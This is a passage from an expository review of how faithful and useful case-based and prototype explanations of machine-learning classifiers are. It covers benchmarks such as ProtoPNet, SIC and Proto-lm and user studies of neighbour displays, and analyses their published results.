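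Patches that look the same to a person can also get very different similarities even without a deliberate attack. Hoffmann and colleagues chose 100 of the 200 species at random and heavily compressed those species' training images as JPEGs, which leaves faint artefacts. They trained ProtoPNets on the compressed and uncompressed images together, then tested them on images of the compressed species with and without compression. In the examples they show, the similarities dropped sharply without compression, and different prototypes had the highest similarities.

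With ResNet-18, accuracy also fell, from 80.2% when the test images had the same pattern of compression as the training images to 44.8% when none were compressed. Only images of the compressed species differ between the two tests. If those species account for half of the images, accuracy on them must have fallen by about 71 points (calculated from the two figures above). The network had evidently used compression artefacts to identify species, even though its explanations paired bird parts with other bird parts.

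The remedy was to compress half of the training images at random, whatever their species. Accuracy with ResNet-18 was then 74.7% with compression and 76.3% without, and the similarities became more stable, though not completely so. This works only if developers already know which artefact to vary.

### Pixels outside the box

*Keep the Faith* proved that ProtoPNet's boxes can mark the wrong region, but did not show how much this matters in trained networks. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) designed a test of this in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. For each photograph, they take the most similar prototype and draw a box around the 10% of pixels with the highest similarity. They then change only pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps chosen to lower the photograph's similarity to the prototype. If the match depended only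 on the pixels in the box, these changes would have no effect.

Two of their measures compare the original box b and similarity g with the box b′ and similarity g′ after the change:

$$\text{location change}=1-\frac{|b\cap b'|}{|b\cup b'|},\qquad \text{activation change}=\frac{g-g'}{g}$$

If the new box has the same size and overlaps half of the old one, the location change is 1 − 0.5/1.5 = 0.67. If similarity falls from 4 to 1, the activation change is 0.75. The other measures are the number of prototypes from other classes that overtake the original one and the drop in accuracy.

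Sacha and colleagues tested four prototype models on bird photographs. ProtoPNet was the most vulnerable on every measure except location change. TesNet was the least vulnerable overall. Its similarity function is probably the reason, since removing its special training losses made little difference. The function projects a patch's embedding onto the prototype instead of measuring the distance between them. ProtoPNet and TesNet both did better with VGG16, an older encoder in which each cell depends on a smaller area of the photograph.

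The proposed remedy passes each training image through the network twice. On the second pass, a mask hides everything outside the region that matched a prototype, and training penalises the difference between the two similarity maps:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=\lVert s-\bar s\rVert_2$$

This improved all four models but lengthened training by about 40%. The best results also used random masking, in which half of the training images had one to six rectangles filled with grey or noise.

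The benchmark looks for damaging changes, so a bad score shows that pixels outside the box can affect a match, but not that they determined it in the original photograph. The limit on these changes, 0.4, is also about 13 times the one Hoffmann and colleagues used, if both studies measure pixel values from 0 to 1. A network that relied on compression artefacts inside the box could still get a good score.

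### Redesigning the model

In *SIC*, presented in 2025, Wolf and colleagues replaced ProtoPNet's patches and stretched heatmaps instead of repairing them. SIC compares the whole image with three real training images per class. If f is the new image's embedding and v_i is the embedding of a stored image, the score of class c is

$$\mu_c=b+\sum_{i=1}^{3}\frac{\text{sim}(f,v_i^c)}{T}$$

where b and T are constants. The three terms show exactly how much each stored image adds to the score. They can all be small if none of the stored images resembles the new one. Wolf and colleagues contrast this with an earlier model whose weights always add up to 1, so that some stored image seems similar whatever the input. SE-GNN's vote has the same property.

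To connect the score to pixels, the encoder uses "B-cos" layers. Each unit in such a layer has a list of weights w of length 1 and computes

$$\text{B-cos}(x;w)=\lVert x\rVert\,|\cos(x,w)|^{B}\,\text{sgn}(\cos(x,w))$$

SIC uses B = 2, so the output is large only when the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights. For a given input x, the whole encoder is equivalent to multiplying the pixel values by a matrix W(x), so the output is exactly the sum of each pixel's contribution.

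SIC displays these shares for the new image and for the stored ones. In one stored image for the class "person", two ceiling lights had high shares, which suggests that the model was responding to anything resembling a pair of eyes. A list of similar images without the shares would not have revealed this.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. In each row, SIC, ProtoPNet and the ordinary networks used the same type of encoder, except that SIC's encoder had B-cos layers.

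| Task | Ordinary network | SIC | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (Pascal VOC) | 96.7 | 97.0 | 89.3 |
| Dog breeds | 87.2 | 83.5 | 49.2 |
| Chest X-rays | 79.8 | 79.1 | 78.7 |

SIC matched the ordinary network on objects, came close on X-rays and scored nearly four points lower on dogs. The comparison with ProtoPNet is less fair, because Wolf and colleagues used its default training settings but searched for the best settings for the other models.

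They also tested the pixel maps on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds with removable beaks, wings, feet, eyes and tails. One metric, correctness, measures whether removing the parts the map ranks as important lowers the model's score accordingly. The comparison included BagNet, which classifies small patches separately and adds up the results.

| Measure (1 is best) | ProtoPNet | BagNet | SIC |
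|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Background independence | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Completeness | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Correctness | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Contrastivity | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

SIC's maps were much better than ProtoPNet's on three of the four explanation measures. But BagNet did about as well without using similar cases, so these scores are evidence about the maps, not the stored images.

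Wolf and colleagues also prove that SIC's maps satisfy all six axioms used in *Keep the Faith*, four of which ProtoPNet's maps violate. The proof treats W(x) as fixed, although changing a pixel changes W(x). The effect can be seen in a single B-cos unit, using an example derived here rather than taken from *SIC*. With weights (1, 0) and input (3, 4), the output is 5 × 0.6² = 1.8, and the two shares are 1.8 and 0. Changing the second input value from 4 to 0 raises the output to 3, so that value affects the output even though its share is zero, which violates the sensitivity axiom. SIC's shares add up correctly, but they do not reliably show how changing a pixel would affect the output.

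### Removing the cited evidence

A more direct test of a case-based explanation is to remove the cases and see whether the prediction changes. Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2023) tried a version of this on text in *Proto-lm*. Like ProtoPNet, their model scores each class by a weighted sum of similarities, but it compares its prototypes with whole texts instead of image patches.

They ranked the prototypes by similarity to the input and removed the top k% by setting their weights to zero. In a separate test, they kept only the top k%. If s is the original score of the predicted class, the two measures are

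$$\text{Comp}=\frac{s-s_{\text{without top }k\%}}{s},\qquad \text{Suff}=\frac{s-s_{\text{only top }k\%}}{s}$$

Higher comprehensiveness (Comp) and lower sufficiency (Suff) are better. Sufficiency here is a drop in score, not Dasgupta and colleagues' probability. For example, if four prototypes contribute 5, 3, 1 and 1 to a score of 10, removing the top one gives a comprehensiveness of 0.5, and keeping only that one gives a sufficiency of 0.5.

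Xie and colleagues used values of k from 1 to 50 and averaged the results over four language tasks. Removing more of the top prototypes generally lowered the score further, and keeping more of them preserved more of the score. Removing the least similar prototypes had little effect. Xie and colleagues concluded that the explanations were faithful.

In *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models*, Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues (2025) reject that conclusion, even though their team includes all three researchers behind Proto-lm. For each prototype, Proto-lm shows the user the training text with the nearest embedding, but it does not use that embedding to calculate its prediction. When Chen and colleagues introduced ProtoPNet, they had already warned that prototypes which take no part in the computation do not always give faithful explanations. Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues measured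 the distance between each prototype and its displayed text in Proto-lm and a similar model, ProtoTEx, and found that it was never zero on either of the two datasets they tested.

The difference in method explains the disagreement. The deletion tests removed prototypes, not the texts shown as explanations, so the results would have been the same with any other texts. The tests do show that prototypes with high similarity affect the score, which is expected because the score is a sum and the tests remove some of its largest terms. Su and colleagues' removal tests on wrapper boxes avoid the problem because they removed the training texts whose labels were counted in the vote.

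Koulogeorge and colleagues identify another fault in Proto-lm and ProtoTEx, which select prototypes for display by closeness alone. A prototype with a similarity of 5 and a weight of 0.2 contributes 1 to the score, and one with a similarity of 3 and a weight of 1 contributes 3, but the display would show the first before the second. Negative weights make the selection harder, since a model can then choose a class mainly because the text does not resemble the other classes.

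Their remedy, Faithful Alignment, selects prototypes by similarity multiplied by weight and removes negative weights. After training, it also replaces each prototype with the nearest embedding of a training text, as ProtoPNet does in projection. They applied it to three prototype models with up to five language models each. Average accuracy rose by 0.7 points for Proto-lm and 0.6 for ProtoPatient, a model designed for medical diagnosis, but fell by about 3 points for ProtoTEx. Some individual losses were much larger. ProtoTEx with the BART language model fell from 77.6% to 63.1% on a small test of whether one sentence implies another. ProtoTEx does not assign its prototypes to classes before training, so projection may replace a prototype with a text from an unsuitable class.

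Koulogeorge and colleagues argue that the repaired models are faithful because of their structure, and say that no existing measure can test faithfulness at the level of whole examples. They did not repeat the deletion tests on the repaired models, where removing a prototype would also have removed the displayed text from the final calculation. They acknowledge that the repair leaves the encoder unexplained.

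### Comparing similarity measures

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, used three tests to compare 14 similarity measures for post-hoc explanations.

- **Model randomisation.** They rank the training examples by similarity to a new case, first with a trained network and then with one whose weights are random. A measure fails if the rankings are too alike, because it then largely ignores what the network has learned.
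- **Identical class.** The most similar training example should have the class that the model predicted.
- **Identical subclass.** They merge the original classes at random into two groups and train a model to distinguish the groups. For a correctly classified image of a cat, the most similar example should be another cat, not a frog that happens to be in the same group.

They treat randomisation as a minimum requirement for faithfulness and the other two tests as minimum requirements for plausibility. Nine of the measures apply distance, cosine similarity or the inner product to the raw input, the last hidden layer or all hidden layers together. The other five use gradients. An example's gradient lists how the model's error on it would change if each weight changed slightly. Two examples have similar gradients if training on them would push the weights in similar directions.

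| Measure | Randomisation | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, raw input | failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Distance, last layer | passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Distance, all layers | failed | 0.848 | 0.691 |
| Cosine, raw input | failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Cosine, last layer | passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine, all layers | failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Inner product, raw input | failed | 0.336 | 0.346 |
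| Inner product, last layer | failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Inner product, all layers | failed | 0.630 | 0.488 |
| Influence function | passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Relative influence function | passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Fisher kernel | passed | 0.226 | 0.180 |
| Inner product of gradients | passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Cosine of gradients | passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine of gradients, which had the best score in both class tests. Part of its success follows from its definition, because an example's gradient depends on its label, and the method uses the predicted label for the new case. For the last layer of a two-class model, one can derive that the cosine of two gradients equals the cosine of the two embeddings if the labels match, and minus that cosine if they do not. When embeddings contain no negative numbers, an example whose label differs from the predicted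 one can therefore never rank above an example whose label matches it. A near-perfect score in the class test shows that the measure uses labels, but it does not show that the retrieved examples led to the prediction.

Influence functions estimate how removing a training example would change the model's error on the new case, so they are the measure most directly concerned with cause. Yet the example ranked highest had the predicted class only 37% of the time. The estimates are rough, and an example can also strongly affect a prediction without resembling the new case.

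The subclass test helps detect class collapse, in which an encoder preserves only the class. With ten classes in two groups of five, choosing at random within the right group would find the right subclass about 20% of the time. Distance and cosine in the last layer scored about 63%, so those encoders had not collapsed completely. But these measures did no better than distance on the raw input, and the scores varied widely around these averages.

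### Label agreement and causal dependence

A study of computer chips shows that agreement between labels can prove very little. Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou (2026), in *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection*, looked for "trojans", malicious circuits hidden in a chip's design. Their classifier, XGBoost, combines many decision trees and uses five measurements of each logic gate to decide whether the gate belongs to a trojan. A separate program then retrieves the five nearest gates from the training data. One passage describes the prediction as a vote among these neighbours, but the reported results use XGBoost's decisions.

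To evaluate the neighbours, Whitten and colleagues calculate "correspondence", the weighted share of neighbours with the predicted label. A neighbour at distance d has the weight

$$\frac{1}{(d+1)^2}$$

If three neighbours with the predicted label are at distances 0, 1 and 1, and two with the other label are at distances 1 and 2, correspondence is 1.50/1.86, or 81%. Correspondence averaged 96.51% over 11,392 test gates, which Whitten and colleagues interpret as strong alignment between the classifier and its precedents.

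The figure is weak evidence of alignment, because 99.4% of the gates are harmless. If the program had shown five training gates chosen at random, about 98.5% of them would have had the label that XGBoost predicted, which is higher than the reported result. This estimate is derived from the published counts and ignores the distance weights. The result for the 72 trojan gates is more informative. Their correspondence was 75.28%, compared with about 31% for random gates, so the nearest gates do carry information about the label.

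Even perfect correspondence would not show that the neighbours caused the predictions. Changing the stored labels of all five retrieved gates would change a k-NN model's prediction, but not that of the trained XGBoost classifier, which does not use the stored gates when it makes a prediction. Those gates may have influenced XGBoost during training, but correspondence does not measure this either. To measure it, researchers would have to remove the gates, retrain the classifier and see whether its prediction changed.

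Correspondence can still be useful as a warning. Whitten and colleagues suggest that engineers review gates with a correspondence below 70%, where two different methods disagree. But the neighbours may be poor precedents for unfamiliar designs. The main test used gates from the same circuits for both training and testing. When the researchers held out whole families of circuits, XGBoost's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.568 to 0.033.

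### What each test can detect

| What researchers change or compare | What the test can detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Faint noise in matched patches | Close matches without visible likeness | How often this happens in ordinary photographs |
| A known artefact, such as compression | Reliance on that artefact | Clues that nobody thought to vary |
| Pixels outside the box | Matches that depend on their surroundings | Which property inside the box matters |
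| Parts of an artificial bird | Pixel maps that rank the parts wrongly | Whether the displayed cases matter |
| Prototypes in the final sum | Prototypes that add little to the score | Displayed texts that misrepresent the prototypes |
| Trained weights, replaced by random ones | Similarity measures that ignore the model | Neighbours that depend on the model but played no part in the prediction |
| Labels of neighbours and predictions | Neighbours that contradict the prediction | Whether the neighbours had any effect |

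The hypothetical X-ray model that recognises pneumonia by a hospital's mark could pass several of these tests. Removing the displayed case would change its prediction, and that case depends on the trained weights and always has the predicted label. With many stored cases per class, the subclass test could reveal that the encoder ignores differences between kinds of pneumonia, but not that the model relies on the mark. Rerunning the model with the mark removed from the X-ray would show whether the prediction depended on it.

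## Studies of how people use neighbour explanations

Researchers have studied whether people like neighbour explanations, whether the explanations help them predict what a model will do, and whether they help people make better decisions. Success in one respect is weak evidence of success in another, and none of these outcomes measures faithfulness.

### Liking and perceived fairness

The annotators' ratings of SE-GNN and the preference votes in GnnXemplar's user study measure only whether people found an explanation plausible. In other studies, researchers have tested whether people see a decision as fair when it is explained with a similar case.

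Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, wrote fictional cases in which a computer made an unwelcome decision, such as refusing someone a loan or a promotion. They explained the decisions in four styles:

- A case-based explanation described one similar person from the past, such as the driver Claire in the insurance example that Dodge quotes.
- An influence explanation listed how strongly each factor counted for or against the person.
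- A sensitivity explanation described what would have had to be different for the decision to change.
- A demographic explanation gave statistics for people of the same age, income or occupation.

In one online experiment, 325 people each saw one style of explanation, or none, for 12 cases. The style made little difference to their ratings. In another, 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same loan or insurance application. They rated case-based explanations lower than sensitivity explanations on whether the process was fair and whether the factors were appropriate. A calculation from the published statistics suggests that style accounted for about 8% of the variation in fairness ratings for loans and 5% for insurance, compared with 3% for loans when each person saw only one style. People therefore rated case-based explanations lower mainly when they could compare them with other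 styles. In interviews with 19 other people, one participant objected that an employee might do well even if a similar colleague had done badly.

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, used the same four styles with a real model, a logistic regression that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Each of 160 online workers saw one style, judged six defendants and rated the fairness of each prediction from 1 to 7. Case-based explanations received lower ratings than influence and demographic explanations, but neither difference was statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.06 and 0.08). The differences appeared only after the researchers adjusted for participants' attitudes to machine learning and to the use of race as a factor.

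The lower ratings may have been justified. Each participant saw six defendants, and for two of them the model trained on the original data would have changed its prediction if the defendant's race had been different. Such defendants made up only about 2% of the test data. They were close to the model's decision boundary, where similar people are often split almost evenly between the two outcomes, and case-based explanations show this split. One participant complained that a defendant had been compared with only 22 identical people, of whom little more than half had reoffended. That is a good reason to doubt the prediction. Influence explanations could not have raised this doubt, because they were the same for every defendant.

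Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, in *Cases are King*, found that people responded well to cases as explanations. Their 89 participants, most of whom had a background in science or technology, judged a system that predicted whether people leaving a pub were over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The system based each prediction on the most similar past case, so the case it displayed was the actual basis for the prediction. Participants rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on how well they helped in assessing the system, how convincing they were and how much trust they inspired. No explanation format received a negative average rating.

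One format added the most similar case with the opposite outcome. Gates and colleagues expected this counterexample to help, because it shows roughly where the boundary between outcomes lies. Instead, this format was rated about 0.3 to 0.4 points lower (using midpoints of the published ranges) than one that added a table of similarities and differences. Every format included at least one case, so the study does not show that people prefer cases to other explanations. About half of the system's predictions on these examples were wrong, and participants did not know which. The errors affected the ratings, but the ratings were still generally favourable.

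### Predicting what the model will do

In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) asked 149 people to predict whether a classifier would label photographs as being about baseball. Participants saw three rounds of 20 photographs and learned the classifier's answer after each one. In the last two rounds, one group also saw each photograph's four nearest neighbours. The table gives the average number of correct predictions.

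| Round | Group without neighbours | Group with neighbours in rounds 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| 3 | 12.8 | 14.3 |

By the last round, neighbours had improved the score by 1.5 points out of 20. But the classifier labelled 14 photographs correctly in every round, so always predicting the correct label would have scored 14, only slightly less than the group with neighbours scored.

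Participants who were shown neighbours did best when most of the neighbours belonged to the class the classifier chose, and worse when few did. This suggests that many of them predicted the neighbours' majority class, which they could do without understanding why the images were similar. The strategy was unreliable because the classifier did not use these neighbours. It applied a set of decision trees to 4,096 features, while Glasgow and colleagues found the neighbours on a map that reduced those features to two numbers.

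The neighbours also made people worse at recognising baseball themselves. Participants who saw them labelled 98.9% of the photographs correctly in the first round, but 92.4% and 93.4% in the next two. Participants who did not see them stayed at about 98%. For one photograph, accuracy was 56% with neighbours and 99% without.

van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, compared examples with rules. Their participants were healthy people who imagined having type 1 diabetes and received advice from a system on how much insulin to take. A rule might state that the advice would change from a low dose to a normal one if the temperature rose above 30 degrees. An example-based explanation described two past situations, one on each side of the decision boundary. On a day of 7 degrees the low dose had been correct, and on a day of 31 degrees the normal dose had been.

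Rules slightly improved people's understanding of how the system would behave in new situations. Van der Waa and colleagues had expected examples to be less useful for this, because people have to work out the boundary for themselves. The two days in the example fit any boundary between 7 and 31 degrees, and people cannot tell from them that temperature was the factor that mattered.

### Accepting and rejecting predictions

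In a common test, people see an image and a model's label for it, and judge whether the label is correct. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) used this test with 161 people on ImageNet, a collection of images mostly of everyday objects and animals, and with 159 people on photographs of dog breeds. Everyone saw the model's confidence score. One group also saw the three nearest training images from the predicted class, and other groups saw heatmaps.

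| Images | Confidence score only | With three neighbours | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 72.4% | 76.1% | +0.5 |
| Dog breeds | 61.7% | 57.2% | −0.4 |

The last column is calculated from the published averages and spreads. On ImageNet, for two of the three kinds of heatmap, people shown neighbours did significantly better than people shown the heatmap. On dogs, people shown neighbours did significantly worse than people shown only the confidence score. Every participant saw three random training images of the predicted class before each question, so both comparisons measure the effect of the *nearest* examples in particular.

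The test images were also unusual in that two thirds had wrong labels, and half of those were wrong because the researchers had added noise to fool the model. Someone who rejected every label would have been right about 67% of the time, which is better than any group did on dogs.

In this experiment, the neighbours were found after the model had made its prediction. A follow-up, *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022), tested models that predict from their neighbours. One was a k-NN classifier that predicted by majority vote over the 20 nearest training images and displayed up to five of them, all from the predicted class. Another, CHM-Corr, took the 50 nearest images, re-ranked them by comparing five pairs of matching patches, and predicted by majority vote over the top 20. It marked the matching patches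 with boxes. About 60 people tested each method on each dataset, and half of the labels they were shown were wrong.

On bird photographs, people who saw the k-NN voters rejected 33.2% of wrong labels, compared with 41.2% for people who saw only an ordinary network's label and confidence score and 53.5% for people who used CHM-Corr. Seeing neighbours that had helped determine the prediction therefore did not keep people from accepting wrong labels. The display contributed to this by leaving out every voter whose label differed from the prediction. A label that won with 11 of 20 votes could appear next to the same kind of images as one that won with all 20, and only the confidence score would differ.

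These comparisons are imperfect because each group judged a different model's labels on different images. These differences may explain why the k-NN group was less accurate on ImageNet (75.8%) than the group without explanations (81.6%), although neighbours had seemed to help in 2021. The clearest comparison is between two groups that both saw CHM-Corr's neighbours, one with the boxes and one without. The boxes raised accuracy on birds from 65.7% to 69.7%, but accuracy on ImageNet was about 77% either way.

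In the insulin study, both examples and rules persuaded people to follow the system's advice even when it was wrong, and neither led to better decisions than no explanation. *HIVE* (2021) reports a similar problem in studies with nearly 1,000 participants, which covered four ways of explaining image classifiers, including the prototype models ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. The explanations led people to trust even wrong predictions, and did not differ enough between correct and incorrect predictions to help people tell them apart.

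*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises *HIVE* for showing participants prototypes sorted by class and without their similarity scores, although many prototype models use the scores of all prototypes together. This objection is fair if *HIVE*'s result is taken as an evaluation of ProtoPNet's full calculation. The result may still apply to simplified displays, which often leave out most of that calculation.

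### Neighbours from several classes

A nearest neighbour from the predicted class will usually look similar to the new image even when the prediction is wrong, because the search selects it for similarity. A reader needs to know whether images from other classes look even more similar. If a bird has a similarity of 0.80 to its nearest neighbour in the predicted species but 0.85 to its nearest neighbour in another species, the comparison counts against the prediction, even though 0.80 alone seems to support it.

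In *PCNN* (probable-class nearest neighbours), Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a display designed for this comparison. It shows the nearest training image from each of the model's five most likely classes, instead of five images from the top class. For bird photographs, 27 people saw the PCNN display and 33 saw neighbours from the predicted class only. Each person judged 30 labels, drawn from a pool in which half were wrong.

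People who saw the PCNN display rejected 49.3% of wrong labels, compared with 22.3% for the other group. Their overall accuracy was also higher, at 64.6% compared with 54.6%, but they accepted fewer of the correct labels, 79.8% compared with 91.0%. The display seems to have made people more sceptical in general as well as better at spotting mistakes.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the model is wrong. The next table shows estimates of how often people would be right if they reacted as they did in the experiments but the models made mistakes at their usual rate on bird photographs. The estimates are calculated from the published results, and the 96.3% for the k-NN voters is calculated from that group's overall accuracy.

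| What people saw | Wrong labels rejected | Correct labels accepted | Right in the experiment | Right at the model's usual error rate | Right if they accepted every label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022: no neighbours | 41.2% | 89.9% | 65.5% | 83.0% | 85.8% |
| 2022: k-NN voters | 33.2% | 96.3% | 64.8% | 87.1% | 85.5% |
| 2022: CHM-Corr with boxes | 53.5% | 86.0% | 69.7% | 80.5% | 83.3% |
| 2023: predicted class only | 22.3% | 91.0% | 54.6% | 83.2% | 88.6% |
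| 2023: PCNN | 49.3% | 79.8% | 64.6% | 76.3% | 88.6% |

The model in the PCNN study was right 88.6% of the time. At that rate, the PCNN display would lead to more mistakes than showing neighbours from the predicted class alone, and accepting every label would lead to fewer than either. If all mistakes count equally, the PCNN display is better when the model is wrong more than about 29% of the time. It could still be better for a more accurate model if accepting a wrong label is much worse than rejecting a correct one. For this model, accepting a wrong label would have to be about 3.2 times as bad.

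These estimates assume that people would behave the same way if mistakes were rarer, which may not be true. The image classifiers also date from 2023 or earlier, and rejecting correct labels becomes a bigger problem as models improve.

One way to reduce that problem is to let the model decide when it is confident and ask people to judge only the remaining cases. In their 2022 study, Nguyen and colleagues calculated how accurate this combination would be. With the k-NN display, it was 1.3 percentage points more accurate than the model alone on ImageNet and 0.7 points less accurate on birds. With CHM-Corr, the gains were 2.5 points on ImageNet and 0.8 points on birds.

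The PCNN study and the blood alcohol study suggest that the display people like best may not be the most useful. Participants in the study by Gates and colleagues found explanations less convincing when they included an alternative outcome, while PCNN's alternatives helped people reject wrong labels. The tasks were very different, so confirming this would require a study that measured how convincing and how useful the same displays were. Gates and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Doyle's group, whose tasks included hospital admissions for bronchiolitis, a lung infection. Counterexamples had little effect overall in that study, but were useful when participants thought the system's recommendation was wrong.

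### Dodge's case against case-based explanation

In his 2022 position paper, Dodge gives four reasons for rejecting case-based explanation for most models: people seem to dislike it, distance is a poor guide to meaning, similar cases are weak evidence, and the method requires access to training data. He adds that some of these criticisms may also apply to k-NN.

Dodge cites Binns and colleagues, his own 2019 experiment and the insulin study as evidence that people dislike case-based explanations. The evidence is weak. Binns and colleagues found clear differences mainly when people compared several styles, and the differences in the 2019 experiment were not statistically significant. The findings he quotes from the insulin study are about understanding, persuasion and performance, not whether people liked the explanations. The favourable ratings in the blood alcohol study also count against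 a general dislike. More importantly, popularity is a poor reason to choose an explanation. An explanation is still useful if people dislike it because it shows that a prediction has little support.

The insulin study better supports a different objection, that examples persuade people to follow bad advice. But rules had the same effect, so replacing examples with rules would not solve the problem.

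Dodge argues that the same distance can matter a great deal near a decision boundary and not at all far from it. Dodge also argues that the recorded features may omit something important, and that adding it can change which cases are nearest. For example, suppose a lender does not record applicants' other debts. One past borrower is 0.05 away from an applicant on the recorded features but differs by 0.60 in other debts. A second borrower is 0.20 away and has the same debts as the applicant. On the recorded features, the first borrower is nearer, but with debts included the distances would be 0.65 and 0.20. Dodge contrasts such cases with chess, where the position of the pieces gives a nearly complete description.

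Missing features also make the model's predictions worse, whichever kind of explanation is used. If the model is k-NN, the first borrower still faithfully explains its answer, and an expert who notices that the two applicants have very different debts has found a flaw in the model. Showing neighbours with different labels also partly reveals the effect of a decision boundary, since mixed labels suggest that the boundary is close.

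Training can also improve the measure of similarity. For PCNN, researchers trained a network to judge whether two bird photographs show the same species. They then compared each new photograph with its nearest neighbour in each of the ten most likely species and chose the species with the highest similarity. This was right 87.7% of the time with the trained network, but only 60.2% with cosine similarity between an existing classifier's embeddings. Cosine similarity was right 85.5% of the time in an ordinary vote among 20 neighbours, so its weakness was in comparing single images from species that look alike.

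This only partly answers the objection. The trained network is more accurate, but how it scores similarity is itself opaque. It also learned from labels that record only whether two birds belong to the same species, so a high score does not show that they are alike in any other way.

### Explanations that contradict the prediction

Third, Dodge argues that a few similar cases are too weak to support the claim that a prediction is right. They can even support the opposite claim, as they did for 16% of the test data in the 2019 experiment. For 24% of the data, between 45% and 55% of the people with identical features had the predicted outcome, which Dodge and colleagues call insufficient justification. The two groups overlap, so the percentages cannot be added.

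These contradictions arose because the model was a logistic regression, which weighted each feature using all 4,222 training examples rather than taking a vote among identical people. When only a few people match a defendant exactly, their outcomes may be due to chance, and the regression may be more reliable than their majority outcome. If two out of five identical people reoffended, for example, there could still be good grounds for predicting that the defendant will reoffend. A contradiction therefore shows that the neighbours do not explain the prediction, but the prediction may still be correct.

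With two classes, a k-NN model that shows its full, unweighted vote avoids such contradictions, but Dodge points out that few people use k-NN. He cites 2021 figures in which k-NN made up at most 3.3% of the models that users of Kaggle, a machine-learning competition platform, reported using. The rarity of k-NN matters less with wrapper boxes, which can add a k-NN vote to an ordinary network.

If the model must remain a regression or an ordinary network, neighbours whose labels contradict the prediction can still be a useful warning, as long as the display does not present them as the reason for the prediction. Filtering them out is riskier, because people in the PCNN study who saw only neighbours from the predicted class accepted more than three quarters of the wrong labels.

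Even a unanimous vote does not prove that a prediction is correct. Dodge compares this with the standards of proof in law, which range from speculation to certainty, and says he does not know which standard an explanation should meet. Other explanations have the same problem. A sensitivity explanation can describe exactly where the decision boundary lies, but it gives no evidence that the boundary is in the right place. Similar cases with known outcomes give some evidence of this, and the strength of that evidence depends on how many cases there are, how closely they match and how much their outcomes vary. Showing users this information is a more modest claim than showing them a single matching case.

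### Privacy and access to training data

Dodge's last argument is that a system can show training examples only if it still has them and is allowed to reveal them. In his example, a delivery robot makes a mistake with Alice's package, and the company might have to tell her about other people's deliveries to explain the mistake with similar cases. Removing names may not be enough, because a combination of details such as birth date, race and location can identify someone. The lender's display of three past borrowers has the same problem. A person who submitted many slightly different applications could also collect the records of many customers, a few at a time.

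The displayed examples do not have to be the ones that trained the encoder. Nguyen and colleagues point out in their 2022 study that users can replace the stored images in their models with another collection. A hospital could therefore train an encoder on confidential records and store only cases from patients who had agreed to their use. The stored cases would still determine the vote, so they would remain a faithful explanation of that step. However, a smaller collection would probably contain fewer close matches, and patients who give consent may differ from those who do not.

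Using prototypes is another way to reveal less about the people in the training data. A KMEx prototype is an average of many training images, and PxGNN generates its prototypes, so neither has to correspond to a real person. But KMEx displays the nearest real image to make a prototype visible, which can again expose a real person's data. A generated example avoids this but has no real outcome. An average can also reveal private information if its cluster contains only a few people.

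Access to training data is a separate difficulty for very large models. Dodge notes that designers cannot count on cheap access to data like the vast amount of text that OpenAI used to train the language model GPT-3. A wrapper box's vote avoids this difficulty because it needs only the labelled examples for a particular task, not the text used to train the underlying language model.
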